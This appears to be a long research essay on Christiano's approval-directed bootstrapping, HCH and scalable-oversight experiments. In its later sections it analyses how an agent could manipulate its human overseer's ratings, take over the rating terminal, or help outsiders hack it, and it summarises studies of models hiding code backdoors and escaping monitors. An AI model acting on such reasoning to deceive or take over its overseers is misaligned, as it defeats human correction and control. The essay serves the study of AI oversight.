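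Similar thresholds exist in hardware. John von Neumann studied circuits that compute everything three times and combine the results with a majority-vote gate that sometimes fails. If the three inputs are each wrong 10% of the time and the gate fails 1% of the time, its output is wrong about 3.7% of the time. If the gate fails 20% of the time, the output is wrong about 22% of the time, which is worse than a single input. Von Neumann's method stops working once the gate fails one time in six.

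Christiano's intuition was that careful people could remove errors faster than they introduced them, but he had no measurements of either rate. The comparison with von Neumann's gates also makes his case look stronger than it is, because the gates fail independently, while copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes.

### Training a predictor to answer

To find considered judgment in practice, Christiano assumes a program called Predict that reads a log of past observations and predicts the next entry very well. Predict also has to make predictions about itself, but he thought this self-reference posed no intrinsic problem. If asked what it won't predict, Predict can assign the same probability to every option, much as *J* outputs yes half the time for the contrary person.

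In his first version, the log *L* contains questions, each followed by its answer. *J*(*Q*) is what Predict expects to come next if someone adds *Q* to the log. When a user asks a question *Q*₀, the system usually makes this one prediction and returns it. With probability 1%, it also carries out a training step:

1. The system computes *J*(*Q*₀) as usual.
2. It generates a random question *Q*.
3. The person spends a few days answering *Q*, calling *J* whenever that helps.
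4. The system adds *Q* and the person's answer to the log.

In the log, *R*[*Q* | *J*] always follows *Q*, so if Predict is perfect, *J*(*Q*) equals *R*[*Q* | *J*]. This equality is the definition of considered judgment. The person can complete the third step because each call to *J* takes only one prediction.

This fails as soon as Predict makes mistakes. Almost every random file is meaningless, so Predict could answer 99.999% of random questions correctly and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. The training step may also change how the person answers. Someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a sensible question about scientific method may reasonably suspect that something odd is going on, and answer differently than they normally would.

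Christiano's repair is to train Predict on the kinds of questions people actually ask *J*. The system now writes a 0 in the log before a question that comes with an answer, and a 1 before a question that appears alone. To compute *J*(*Q*), it adds a 0 and then *Q*, and predicts the answer. The training step becomes:

1. The system computes *J*(*Q*₀).
2. It adds a 1 to a copy of the log and asks Predict which question comes next. It uses this prediction as *Q*.
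3. The person answers *Q*, calling *J* as before.
4. The system picks at random one of the questions that *J* answered in the first and third steps. Half the time it records this question after a 1. The other half, it records *Q* and the person's answer after a 0.

Predict thus learns which questions *J* receives, and the system draws its training questions from that distribution. Because *Q*₀ is among the candidates in the last step, users' questions keep entering the log. If the person makes 20 calls per question, then in the long run about one training question in 21 resembles a user's question, and the rest resemble questions that came up while the person was answering others.

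The bootstrapping scheme gets the same benefit more simply, because it uses a coin to select reviews from the actions and answers Arthur actually produces. But neither training method determines which fixed point the system reaches, so the answer it settles on depends on where training started. If the person copies *J* on some question and the first recorded answer is yes, Predict will return yes, the person will copy it, and the new log entry will match the prediction.

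### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano named the endless consultation HCH in a post of 29 January 2016, and later writers use that name. In the post, reissued as *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), he imagines that Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Christiano credits to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The machine satisfies the same equation as considered judgment, *J* = *R*[*J*].

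Christiano called HCH his best precise specification of a person's enlightened judgment, though he thought it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build the perfect imitation, so he defined three versions that engineers could approximate:

- **HCHᴾ** is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- **max-HCHᴬ** is the output of a reinforcement learning algorithm A, one that learns by trial and error to earn high scores, when it maximises the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
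- **HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ** is a market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

If A is Arthur's learning algorithm and it outputs actions, max-HCHᴬ is the bootstrapping post's agent, which maximises E[*H*(*a*; Arthur)]. Christiano described the loop 13 months before he gave it this name.

It matters which system does the judging. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the post, contrasts max-HCHᴬ with an agent that maximises the score the ideal HCH would assign. Christiano thought the second agent much more likely to act well. But no one can get a score from HCH, so engineers can't train that agent by conventional methods. They can train max-HCHᴬ, because a real person with a real assistant can rate its outputs.

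Independent checks affect an agent that maximises ratings differently from one that imitates answers. For an imitator that otherwise copies, an independent yes 10% of the time was enough to rule out every other solution. Suppose that, in the solution where every instance of Arthur hides the road sign, Hugh sometimes looks at the camera footage. When he doesn't look, he rates "No, nothing" 0.9, because the other instances support it, and rates a truthful reply about the sign 0.3. When he looks, he rates "No, nothing" 0 and the truthful reply 1. If he looks in 10% of reviews, hiding the sign has an expected rating of 0.81 and mentioning it has 0.37, so every instance continues to hide it.

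With these invented figures, Hugh would have to look in more than 37.5% of reviews for honesty to earn a higher expected rating. He could lower that threshold by being less confident about what he hasn't verified. If his unverified ratings were 0.6 and 0.5, looking in slightly more than 9% of reviews would be enough.

A reader called cousin_it raised the problem of many fixed points in the discussion of Christiano's 2018 post. HCH might give a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into repeating it, or it might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. cousin_it asked whether a practical approximation would lead to the right fixed point. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions, even for one particular human, if the questions aren't well-founded. He replied that if some solution is bad, designers have to work to rule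 it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

Another reader, Richard_Kennaway, asked how the recursion ends. The machine goes unused if the real Hugh never asks it anything, but if he responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of him must do the same, and so must every later copy. Vaniver agreed that passing the question on unchanged creates an infinite tower of copies, none of whom works on it. But Hugh can answer the questions he finds easy and divide the others into parts. To prove a conjecture, he might ask for proofs of three simpler statements. The copy who receives the first might divide it again, and a later copy might receive something he can prove at once.

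All these copies are the same Hugh, but they behave differently because they receive different questions. Vaniver added that each question could include a record of how far Hugh has already divided it, and that a copy who gets stuck could tell the copy who asked. Hugh can use such a record to make the process well-founded, so that every chain of questions ends. If each question comes with a limited number of calls, he divides the remaining calls among its parts, and a copy with none left answers alone. The chain may still end before anyone has solved the problem.

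Kennaway reached a similar rule himself, that Hugh should only ask the machine questions "smaller" than the one he has. But he doubted that this gained anything, arguing that at best the machine would return the answer Hugh would have reached without help, only faster. An unaided Hugh might need several lifetimes to reach it, though, and would have to remember his earlier work. Each copy has a few days and knows only what its question tells it. How much ability the overseer gains from consultation depends on whether many short efforts can add up to one long one.

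## Whether the assisted overseer can keep ahead of the agent

Approval-directed bootstrapping raises the limit on the agent's capability only if Hugh, with Arthur's help, can recognise the good actions that Arthur finds. Christiano pointed out that the trained version of the scheme, max-HCHᴬ, can't be more capable than the learning algorithm behind it. He didn't know whether it would be as capable, but his intuition was that it probably could be. He also noted that a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's judgment.

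He is optimistic. He argues that Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows, that extra time and copies can make up for a small difference in ability, and that a start that is roughly right may correct itself.

### Two boxes and a diamond

In Christiano's two-box example, Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what Arthur knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that Arthur may open one box and a delivery note gives box A a 60% chance of holding the diamond. Arthur has also weighed the boxes, and the note and weights together give box B an 80% chance. If Hugh has seen only the note, he rates opening A 0.6 and opening B 0.4, so Arthur opens A even though his own evidence favors B. If Arthur tells him the weights, Hugh rates B 0.8 and A 0.2, and Arthur opens B. The diamond may still be in A, but B is the best choice on that evidence.

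Christiano thought such a system was far more feasible to build if the overseer needed only the agent's knowledge, since engineers can collect ratings from a person who has just learned two weights from an assistant.

Arthur's knowledge has to inform the judgment that Hugh himself forms. Hugh and Arthur together seem to meet the condition automatically, since the team has everything Arthur knows, but Christiano remarked that a human plus an AI is only trivially "as smart as" the AI. If Hugh asked Arthur what rating to give and wrote down the number, the pair would be as well informed as Arthur, but Hugh would not be overseeing anything.

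### Hidden knowledge

Arthur can easily tell Hugh two weights, but much of what a trained agent knows can't be stated so easily. Gradient descent adjusts the agent's internal numbers until its actions succeed, and in the process the agent learns to reason about the world in ways nobody wrote down. Suppose Arthur has seen a million boxes in training and now favours B because of a faint pattern in the grain of the wood. Hugh can study the same million boxes, but as Christiano observed, nothing guarantees that his explicit study will capture everything the agent learned from them.

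Hidden knowledge is information that the agent uses in choosing an action but that the assisted overseer lacks when rating that action. Christiano calls the problem of eliminating hidden knowledge "informed oversight".

Hugh could refuse to approve anything he doesn't understand, but Arthur would then open box A, and Hugh's understanding would again limit how well Arthur can act. Hugh's caution would also put him at a disadvantage to developers who reward their agents for results, because their agents would be more useful.

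Hugh could instead go by Arthur's record. If choices based on the grain have been right nine times in ten, he might rate the next one 0.9 without understanding it. A commenter on Christiano's work asked why this wouldn't be enough, since the overseer can see that such actions turn out well. Christiano replied that the agent may then know something the overseer doesn't, such as why an action that looks good is actually bad.

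Suppose Arthur can tell a diamond from cut glass and Hugh can't. Hugh rates either one 0.9 and an empty box 0. If Arthur is certain of finding glass and 80% sure of finding a diamond, fetching glass has an expected rating of 0.9 and trying for the diamond has one of 0.72. Arthur therefore brings glass every time and keeps getting high ratings. One of Christiano's examples was plagiarism in art, where an agent can copy a painting the overseer hasn't seen, and the overseer can't tell the copy from original work.

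The commenter replied that people also take actions with consequences they didn't foresee, and asked why it should be worse when an agent proposes the action and a person approves it. Christiano answered that a person who makes a sophisticated decision generally understands why it works, unless they were lucky or found it by a very powerful search. Training an agent is a search of that kind. But he also granted that people often approve of something because similar things have worked before. He accepted that an overseer who stopped reasoning this way would fall behind, and that reasoning this way brings the risk back even for an approval-directed agent. This is a large concession. The diamond argument covers how much Hugh needs to know, but not how he could come to know it.

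Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem by itself. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a stack of supervisors who see only text, each receiving only what the layer below passes on. Later supervisors therefore can't have more information than earlier ones had. Ten people who read "B, because of the grain" know no more about the grain than one does. The result doesn't apply if the layers also pass on other evidence, such as a record of the documents a model retrieved. Unlike a passive reader, Hugh can also keep asking Arthur new questions, though he still learns only what Arthur puts into its answers.

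Some researchers are trying to get at the knowledge more directly. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains an observer to answer questions about an assistant model. It compares the observer with alternatives including asking the assistant itself, giving the transcript to a more capable model, and decoding the assistant's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. A model that reads only the transcript can't see what the assistant computed but didn't write down. Decoding the activations may recover that information, if it can be done reliably.

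### Making up a gap with time

Even if Arthur hid nothing, it might reason better than Hugh from the same facts. Christiano thought the users of such systems would need to be roughly their intellectual peers, but he considered it enough to be "within striking distance". For example, a person could take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds. They could use any available technology, including other approval-directed agents, or hand the job to someone they trusted. He didn't claim that this could go on forever, but he wanted human involvement to last until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is today, by which time he expected current thinking about AI to be obsolete.

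If Arthur decides in three seconds and Hugh takes three eight-hour days, Hugh has nearly 29,000 times as long. How much more capable this makes him depends on the task. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead for both players multiplies the number of positions by about 900. If Hugh checked every position, the extra time would let him see only about one and a half moves further. Even with the best methods for skipping irrelevant lines, he would see only about three moves further.

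If Arthur sees eight moves further ahead than Hugh, Hugh can't catch up by working longer in the same way. He needs to know which lines of play are worth examining, and Arthur can suggest them. Extra time helps more on tasks where checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Someone who could never have discovered a mathematical proof may still be able to verify it line by line in an afternoon.

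Long reviews also have to be rare. Christiano gave the example of an overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the agent. The overseer has to evaluate fewer than one in ten of the agent's decisions to keep its total cost below the agent's.

### The four-year-old

Consulting copies of oneself doesn't help everyone. Christiano considered a four-year-old answering a question about political economy. Even with a few days and the oracle from his definition of considered judgment, the child's answer would probably be no better than the first one that came to mind. An adult with only a few seconds per question wouldn't do well either.

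Christiano thought there was a good chance that an adult with a few days, unlike the child, is competent enough to reach answers far beyond their own ability by organising their consultations with the oracle well. He called this property universality. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply. An adult can also have the oracle carry out any computation that fits into a gigabyte of memory, by working out one step and then asking for the result of the remaining computation. Christiano expected the child to play chess terribly even with the oracle, and the adult to play perfectly or close to it.

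These are favourable examples. Chess and computation have rules an adult can use to check each step, and the child fails because it can't apply them reliably. Adults have no such rules for political economy, so success at chess is little evidence of whether a threshold exists there or which side of it adults are on.

Christiano accepted that if there were no threshold at all, the child's failure would strongly suggest that an adult's considered judgment is wrong too. He thought this might be acceptable, because the considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than the adult is. That would be a good result for someone who wanted advice, but it may not be enough for an overseer. Even if Hugh's judgment became much better than it was before, it might still not be good enough to evaluate Arthur.

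### A billion days of work

In the discussion of Christiano's HCH post, cousin_it asked him what the endless consultation could achieve with limited resources. If each person can think for one day and put ten questions to the next level, and there are ten levels in total, what is the hardest problem the group could solve?

One person at the top consults ten, who consult a hundred, and so on down to a billion people at the bottom. The total is

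1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 days of work,

or about three million years. Nine-tenths of these people are at the bottom level and can't consult anyone.

Christiano guessed that the group could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, provided people could use pointers. A pointer is a short reference to a stored piece of work, which lets someone pass on a long result without reading or copying all of it. He said the answer would depend on the person and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic.

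cousin_it doubted it, because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked Christiano to explain the guess, perhaps by describing a typical day for people at different levels of the tree. The thread contains no reply.

This group has enough time for the work, but nobody in it ever has more than one day's acquaintance with the problem. Einstein, who already knew calculus, spent about eight years on general relativity, and the group has some 380,000 times as many days. Some of the work could be divided into one-day pieces. A person can differentiate an expression by following written rules, without being fluent in calculus, and another person can check the result. It is much less clear who would notice that a falling person feels no weight and see that a theory of gravity could start from there. That took someone who had thought about many things together. For Christiano's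 guess to be right, the group must replace such a person with instructions that someone can follow within a day.

Another reader, Rafael Harth, noted that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and thinking time. He wrote that it is unclear whether any person with an hour per question would reach superintelligent answers, and that this depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small parts and working on each part separately.

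In bootstrapping, Hugh consults a trained agent instead of a billion copies of himself. The agent may already be fluent in calculus, because it learned from far more material than a person can read in a day. That answers cousin_it's worry, but it brings back the problem of hidden knowledge. If Hugh could have worked out everything Arthur knows through a tree of one-day tasks, he could in principle check it all the same way. But the fluency Arthur gained in training doesn't come with a record of steps for Hugh to check.

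### People helped by a language model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable assistant. It used a design called sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less so than experts. Ordinary participants try to get the model to perform well without expert help, and the researchers then have experts evaluate the results or check them against a list of correct answers.

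The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Five people used it to answer 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. Another five used it to answer 100 questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. The second group had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Everyone also answered a separate 100 questions without the model.

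| Who answered | Exam questions, % correct | Timed reading, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A person assisted by the model beat the best automatic method by about ten percentage points on both tasks. The assisted person was better than the model at judging when to trust the model's output, which the small-steps argument requires.

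The participants' notes suggest how they did it. They came to trust the model on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the exam questions, they often asked the model separately whether each answer was true or false, clearing the conversation in between, much as Hugh might put related questions to new instances of Arthur. On the reading task, they asked it for quotations and looked them up in the story.

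Participants were also too confident in some of their answers. On the exam questions, help from the model raised average confidence by 26 points, from 54% to 80%, but raised accuracy by only 18 points. When the combined vote reached 99%, the highest confidence allowed, it was right 81% of the time. In about one in five such cases, Hugh would have given nearly the top rating to a wrong answer. On the reading task, where people could check the model against the text, average confidence with the model was 75% and accuracy was 77%. The most confident votes were still wrong 12% of the time.

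Bowman and colleagues didn't claim to have found a method good enough for more capable systems. They showed participants the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer wouldn't have. They also left out the best person in each group of five, because that person did much better without help than the others and better than the model. This kept the model's ability above the participants', as the design requires, but made it harder to see cases where help from the model fails. They didn't train the model on the participants' answers, so the experiment tested one round of assistance and not the bootstrapping loop. The ten-point margin was measured with a 2022 model, so we can't infer from it how much an ordinary person would add to a much stronger one.

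### Chains of overseers

Bootstrapping requires the overseer to succeed again each time the agent improves. If there are 20 independent steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 90% chance that all 20 succeed, each would need about a 99.5% chance.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what the chance per step might be. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop it:

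- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two models is arguing for the truth.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping.

Skill was measured with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the opponent's rating is *d* points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model had a separate rating for each of its two roles in a game, and a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers.

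The researchers then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and the chain succeeds only if every step does. In one of their settings, an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, but the target model is 500 points stronger than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, it is only 50 points behind in each, and the chain succeeds 18% of the time. With three steps, the overseer is ahead in each, but the chain succeeds only 16% of the time because all three steps must go right.

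For a target 400 general points above the first overseer, the best chains succeeded in 13.5% of cases in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These figures are calculated from single steps, since nobody ran the chains. The opponents were also told to be adversaries, whereas Arthur is supposed to answer each of Hugh's questions as Hugh would want. The figures are therefore a poor forecast for bootstrapping, but they show that a chain is far from safe when each step is a close contest. More encouragingly, general ability improved overseers more than it improved their opponents in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code it improved the opponents more, although the stronger models mainly got better at writing backdoors that worked, not at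 hiding them.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones. On chess puzzles, they found that training a chain of increasingly large models could work better than training the largest directly on the smallest one's answers. Two groups tried this again in 2026 and got different results.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also used chess puzzles. The first teacher had 0.6 billion parameters and solved 6.9% of them. Its answers trained a larger model, whose answers trained a still larger one, and so on up to 14 billion parameters. In some runs, the researchers first removed answers that were probably wrong, using a small network that estimates from the teacher's activations whether its answer is right. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each student solved.

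| Source of training answers | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model directly | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain of models | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Smallest model directly, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain of models, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct solutions | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

With the filter, the chain improved the largest student by about four points over direct teaching, compared with only one point without it. The student trained with the filter also did better than one that learned from the same number of correct solutions. About 95% of the answers the filter kept from the smallest model were correct, even though that model fails on most puzzles.

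Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found no benefit from chains in mathematics. Their students wrote their own solutions, and the teacher scored each word or part of a word by how likely the teacher was to have written it. The researchers trained only the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, and it solved 39.8% of the test problems. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% when this model taught it directly and 76.8% at the end of a full chain. All eight chains ended slightly below direct teaching. In one case a teacher that scored 53.0% produced a worse student than the 39.8% teacher, so an overseer that performs better at the task doesn't always train a better agent.

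The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Intermediate steps on their own changed the largest students' scores by about a point in either direction, and the large gain in chess came from filtering out bad answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed puzzles with known solutions to train the filter. They found that a filter trained on one set of questions often works on another set of the same type, so easy questions with known answers can help with hard ones. It worked less well on a different type of task. Hugh most needs a filter for questions where nobody has reliable answers, and he would have to trust that a filter trained on other questions still works there.

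In both studies, the weak teacher mainly brought out abilities the larger student already had. Bao and colleagues found that every student with a smaller teacher outperformed that teacher, which supports the idea that a weaker overseer can usefully train a stronger agent. But these chains are closer to Christiano's variant in which Arthur oversees its own successor than to bootstrapping, in which a person keeps giving the ratings with the agent's help.

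Multiplying probabilities can also help the overseer. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person decides whether to accept one model's answer using a series of checks. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If a false claim has a 30% chance of passing each check and must pass five, it gets through about 0.24% of the time. If Hugh also botches 5% of checks, and a botched check passes anything, the figure rises to about 0.42%. These figures hold only if the checks fail independently. If Hugh asks Arthur the same question five times and Arthur has a blind spot about it, the repeated checks add no protection.

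### Landing in the crater

The calculation for 20 steps assumes that a failed step can't be corrected. Christiano gave a reason to think approval-directed agents could recover from mistakes. He grouped them with systems that do what the user would tell them to do and systems that learn the user's short-term preferences, and called them all act-based agents. He argued that an act-based agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed.

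The same goes for less drastic cases. An agent that starts close to the right interpretation of human preferences will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the user's answers will then bring it closer. Christiano pictured the right behaviour at the centre of a "massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough. All of these lead to the same outcome in the long run, so designers only have to build an agent that starts with one of them.

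According to Christiano, Yudkowsky objected to how such an agent might generalise. A system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, for some notion of utility it has inferred from their behaviour. This could fit everyday cases very well. But the learned notion wouldn't be identical to human values, and the action that maximised it might kill the users, leaving no one to correct the agent, or do something else that nobody could undo.

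Christiano wasn't convinced. He argued that such a system would be making an objectively bad prediction about people, one that would look comically bad to a human. He thought the real issue was how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, and whether people find this easy only because they are human themselves. He didn't claim to have settled that.

The two also disagreed about whether anyone could find out in time. Christiano wanted to leave as much as possible to learning. An agent told to "paint all the cars pink" should learn from human judgments that people reject plans with huge side effects, without designers having to define a side effect. He considered it an empirical question how hard such things are to learn, and noted that hand-written solutions have a poor record in AI compared with learned ones.

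Yudkowsky worried that experiments wouldn't answer the question before mistakes become fatal. If simple systems went wrong, Christiano could say that better predictors would fix the problem, and even if he was right, they might come too late. If simple systems did well, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were just like the training problems and that the hard part remained untested. He didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

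His point also applies to the experiments on chains and assisted people, because all of them used questions with known answers. These experiments can show that a method fails, but not that it will work for an agent whose actions nobody can check.

Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, thought the crater argument was sound for actions people ordinarily take. A good ordinary action probably has many others near it that are good enough. But an agent that searches for the highest-rated action may find an extreme one that the designers never thought of and that scores well only because the model of human approval is wrong there.

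Suppose, to use invented figures, that Arthur's model of Hugh wrongly gives the top rating to one in 10,000 ordinary actions. If the agent picked an ordinary action at random, it would take one of these misjudged actions 0.01% of the time. If it compared a million candidates, about 100 would be misjudged, and it would take one of them unless a good action also got the top rating. Carey mentioned a compromise called quantilizing, in which the agent picks at random from the best-rated portion of ordinary actions. If it picked from the top 1%, it would take a misjudged action at most 1% of the time, but it would also give up most of what a harder search could find.

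In the discussion of his essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano wrote that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the actions he judges, but that even a dumb process will eventually find actions Hugh evaluates poorly if it searches far enough. Hugh therefore has to keep ahead of Arthur's search as well as its reasoning. A faster computer can widen that search without making Arthur a better adviser to Hugh.

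## Whether the agent can manipulate the judgment it serves

A wider search also covers more of the things Arthur could say to Hugh. Training pushes Arthur toward high ratings from Hugh, and in bootstrapping Arthur talks to Hugh, often during a review. If some sentence would make Hugh rate carelessly, a strong enough search may find it.

Christiano wrote on Arbital that Arthur, the agent, might eventually work out that "Hugh's approval" means whatever rating Hugh, its overseer, later enters, but that it would "make no effort to manipulate these judgments". He contrasted Arthur with AIXI, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) describe as a mathematical solution to the problem of collecting as much reward as possible in an unknown environment that some computer program could reproduce. If a person gives AIXI its reward, influencing that person is one way for AIXI to collect more.

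### An agent that looks one step ahead

One reader of the 2014 essay thought that an Arthur who learns from examples looks a lot like AIXI with a one-step horizon, which maximises only its next reward. Such an agent might learn that the best action is to take over the terminal where Hugh enters ratings and give itself the highest rating.

The reply was that a short-sighted AIXI attempts a takeover only if it can succeed in a single step, which makes it far less frightening than one that plans ahead. The reader answered that what counts as a step depends on the model Arthur has learned. An action could immediately cut the connection between Arthur and the terminal, then take as long as needed to get access, with no rating in between. The reader also imagined an argument that would give Hugh alien values and a high opinion of Arthur as soon as he read it, and suggested that Arthur would show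 it to him.

Christiano answered that Arthur's choice can affect a rating in two ways. It determines which action Hugh rates, and it may also change Hugh. AIXI takes both effects into account, while Arthur considers only the first. In Christiano's example, action X makes Hugh add 0.2 to all his ratings, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh normally rates X 0.5 and Y 0.6, then after X he would rate them 0.7 and 0.8. One-step AIXI takes X because it would receive 0.7 for X and only 0.6 for Y. Arthur takes Y because Hugh would rate it 0.1 higher than X in whatever state Arthur believes Hugh is in.

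Christiano pointed out that this works only if Hugh rates actions that Arthur did not take. If Hugh rated only actions Arthur had already taken, every rating of X would come after X had influenced him. Arthur would learn 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, and would behave like one-step AIXI even though no one intended it.

### The choice between NULL and HACK

The reader pressed Christiano on the argument that changes Hugh's values, and Christiano reduced the case to two actions: NULL, which does nothing, and HACK, which changes Hugh's values. He gave no figures, so the ratings here are invented.

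| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from a hacked Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| NULL | 0.9 | 0 |
| HACK | 0 | 1 |

If one-step AIXI does nothing, Hugh stays as he is and gives it an approval rating of 0.9. If it hacks Hugh, the hacked Hugh gives it a rating of 1, so it hacks him.

Arthur first estimates the probability *p* that Hugh will be hacked, and holds that estimate fixed while it compares the actions. Their expected ratings are

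NULL: 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 0.9(1 − *p*)

HACK: 0 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = *p*

so Arthur hacks only if *p* is greater than 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47.

Christiano's formula in the discussion swaps the two probabilities, multiplying the unhacked Hugh's ratings by the chance of a hack. Taken literally, it implies that Arthur hacks when *p* is below about 0.53. This must be a slip, because Christiano concludes that Arthur hacks if the probability is high enough.

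The case is awkward because Arthur itself decides whether to hack Hugh. If Arthur is certain that it won't, *p* is 0, NULL wins by 0.9 to 0, and Arthur does nothing, as it expected. If Arthur is certain that it will, *p* is 1, HACK wins by 1 to 0, and Arthur hacks Hugh, again as it expected. The rule has more than one fixed point and doesn't determine which one Arthur reaches. Christiano accepted this. He thought it was hard to know what would happen in practice, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to break the tie. He still considered it a different problem from AIXI's, because AIXI hacks whenever hacking would increase its reward, while Arthur has no reason to hack unless it already expects a hack.

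How strongly Hugh objects also matters. If he prefers NULL by a margin *d*, and the hacked Hugh would prefer HACK by a margin *e*, Arthur hacks when *p* exceeds *d*/(*d* + *e*). Ratings run from 0 to 1, so *e* is at most 1. With *e* at 1, the threshold is near one half if Hugh rates NULL 0.9 and HACK 0, but it falls to about 9% if he can't quite see the harm and rates them 0.6 and 0.5.

Arthur may also expect a hack by outsiders, and Christiano thought that external actors were now the main vulnerability. If a rival has an even chance of seizing Hugh's terminal and would reward Arthur for helping, *p* is 0.5, which is above the threshold, so Arthur helps. On Arbital, Christiano also describes a case in which false ratings could influence Arthur as soon as it expects them, and the resulting change in its behaviour might be what lets someone enter them.

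### Rating an action before it happens

Christiano didn't want the design to depend on this distinction between Arthur and AIXI. He wrote that two other protections mattered more: making actions too small to contain an attack, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen.

The bootstrapping post uses that definition, because someone asks Hugh to rate the action instead of letting Arthur take it. Hugh therefore rates HACK before anything has hacked him, and he gives it 0. Unless an outsider hacks him first, *p* is 0 and Arthur does nothing.

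*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 essay, relates this idea to an older trick for agents that might tamper with their own goals. An agent built to maximise the output of a scoring formula may rewrite the formula to return higher scores. Designers can avoid this by having the agent score its plans with its current formula, which gives a low score to the plan of rewriting it. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski suggested in 2018 that approval-direction does the same thing, with a person's judgment in place of the formula. If the agent considers brainwashing Hugh, the present Hugh judges that plan and disapproves.

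The essay offers human pride as evidence that this approach can work in a capable mind. In its example, Alex prides himself on his honesty because someone he admires values honesty. He wants that person's approval, but he wouldn't trick them into thinking he is honest, because he imagines their reaction while planning the trick, and that counts against it. This shows at most that such a motive can exist and sometimes decide what someone does. One commenter asked what would correct Alex if the approval he imagines drifted away from what is actually good. The essay doesn't claim to have a plan for building an AI this way.

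It also names two difficulties that Demski had raised. A person going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Hugh couldn't rate that many, so an AI would need a learned imitation of him to judge its plans, and the imitation may differ from the real Hugh. The imitation also knows no more than Hugh does, so it can't evaluate a plan that depends on physics he has never heard of. Bootstrapping addresses this by letting the judge consult Arthur, but Arthur's advice could itself hack Hugh. The protection works only if nothing that reaches Hugh while he rates a plan can hack him.

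### When Hugh has to read the answer

Christiano acknowledged part of this on Arbital about a year later. He wrote that once real people supply the ratings, the incentive to manipulate them applies only when a person looks at an action, not when Arthur carries it out. But training could then favour actions that distort the judgment of anyone who merely views them. He noted that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

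A reader of the reissued essay imagined a perfect simulation of Hugh in a box, who hears a description of each possible course of action and turns a dial to show how much he approves. The reader argued that the search would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes him. Christiano replied that the damage would come from describing the sequence to Hugh, not from Arthur carrying it out.

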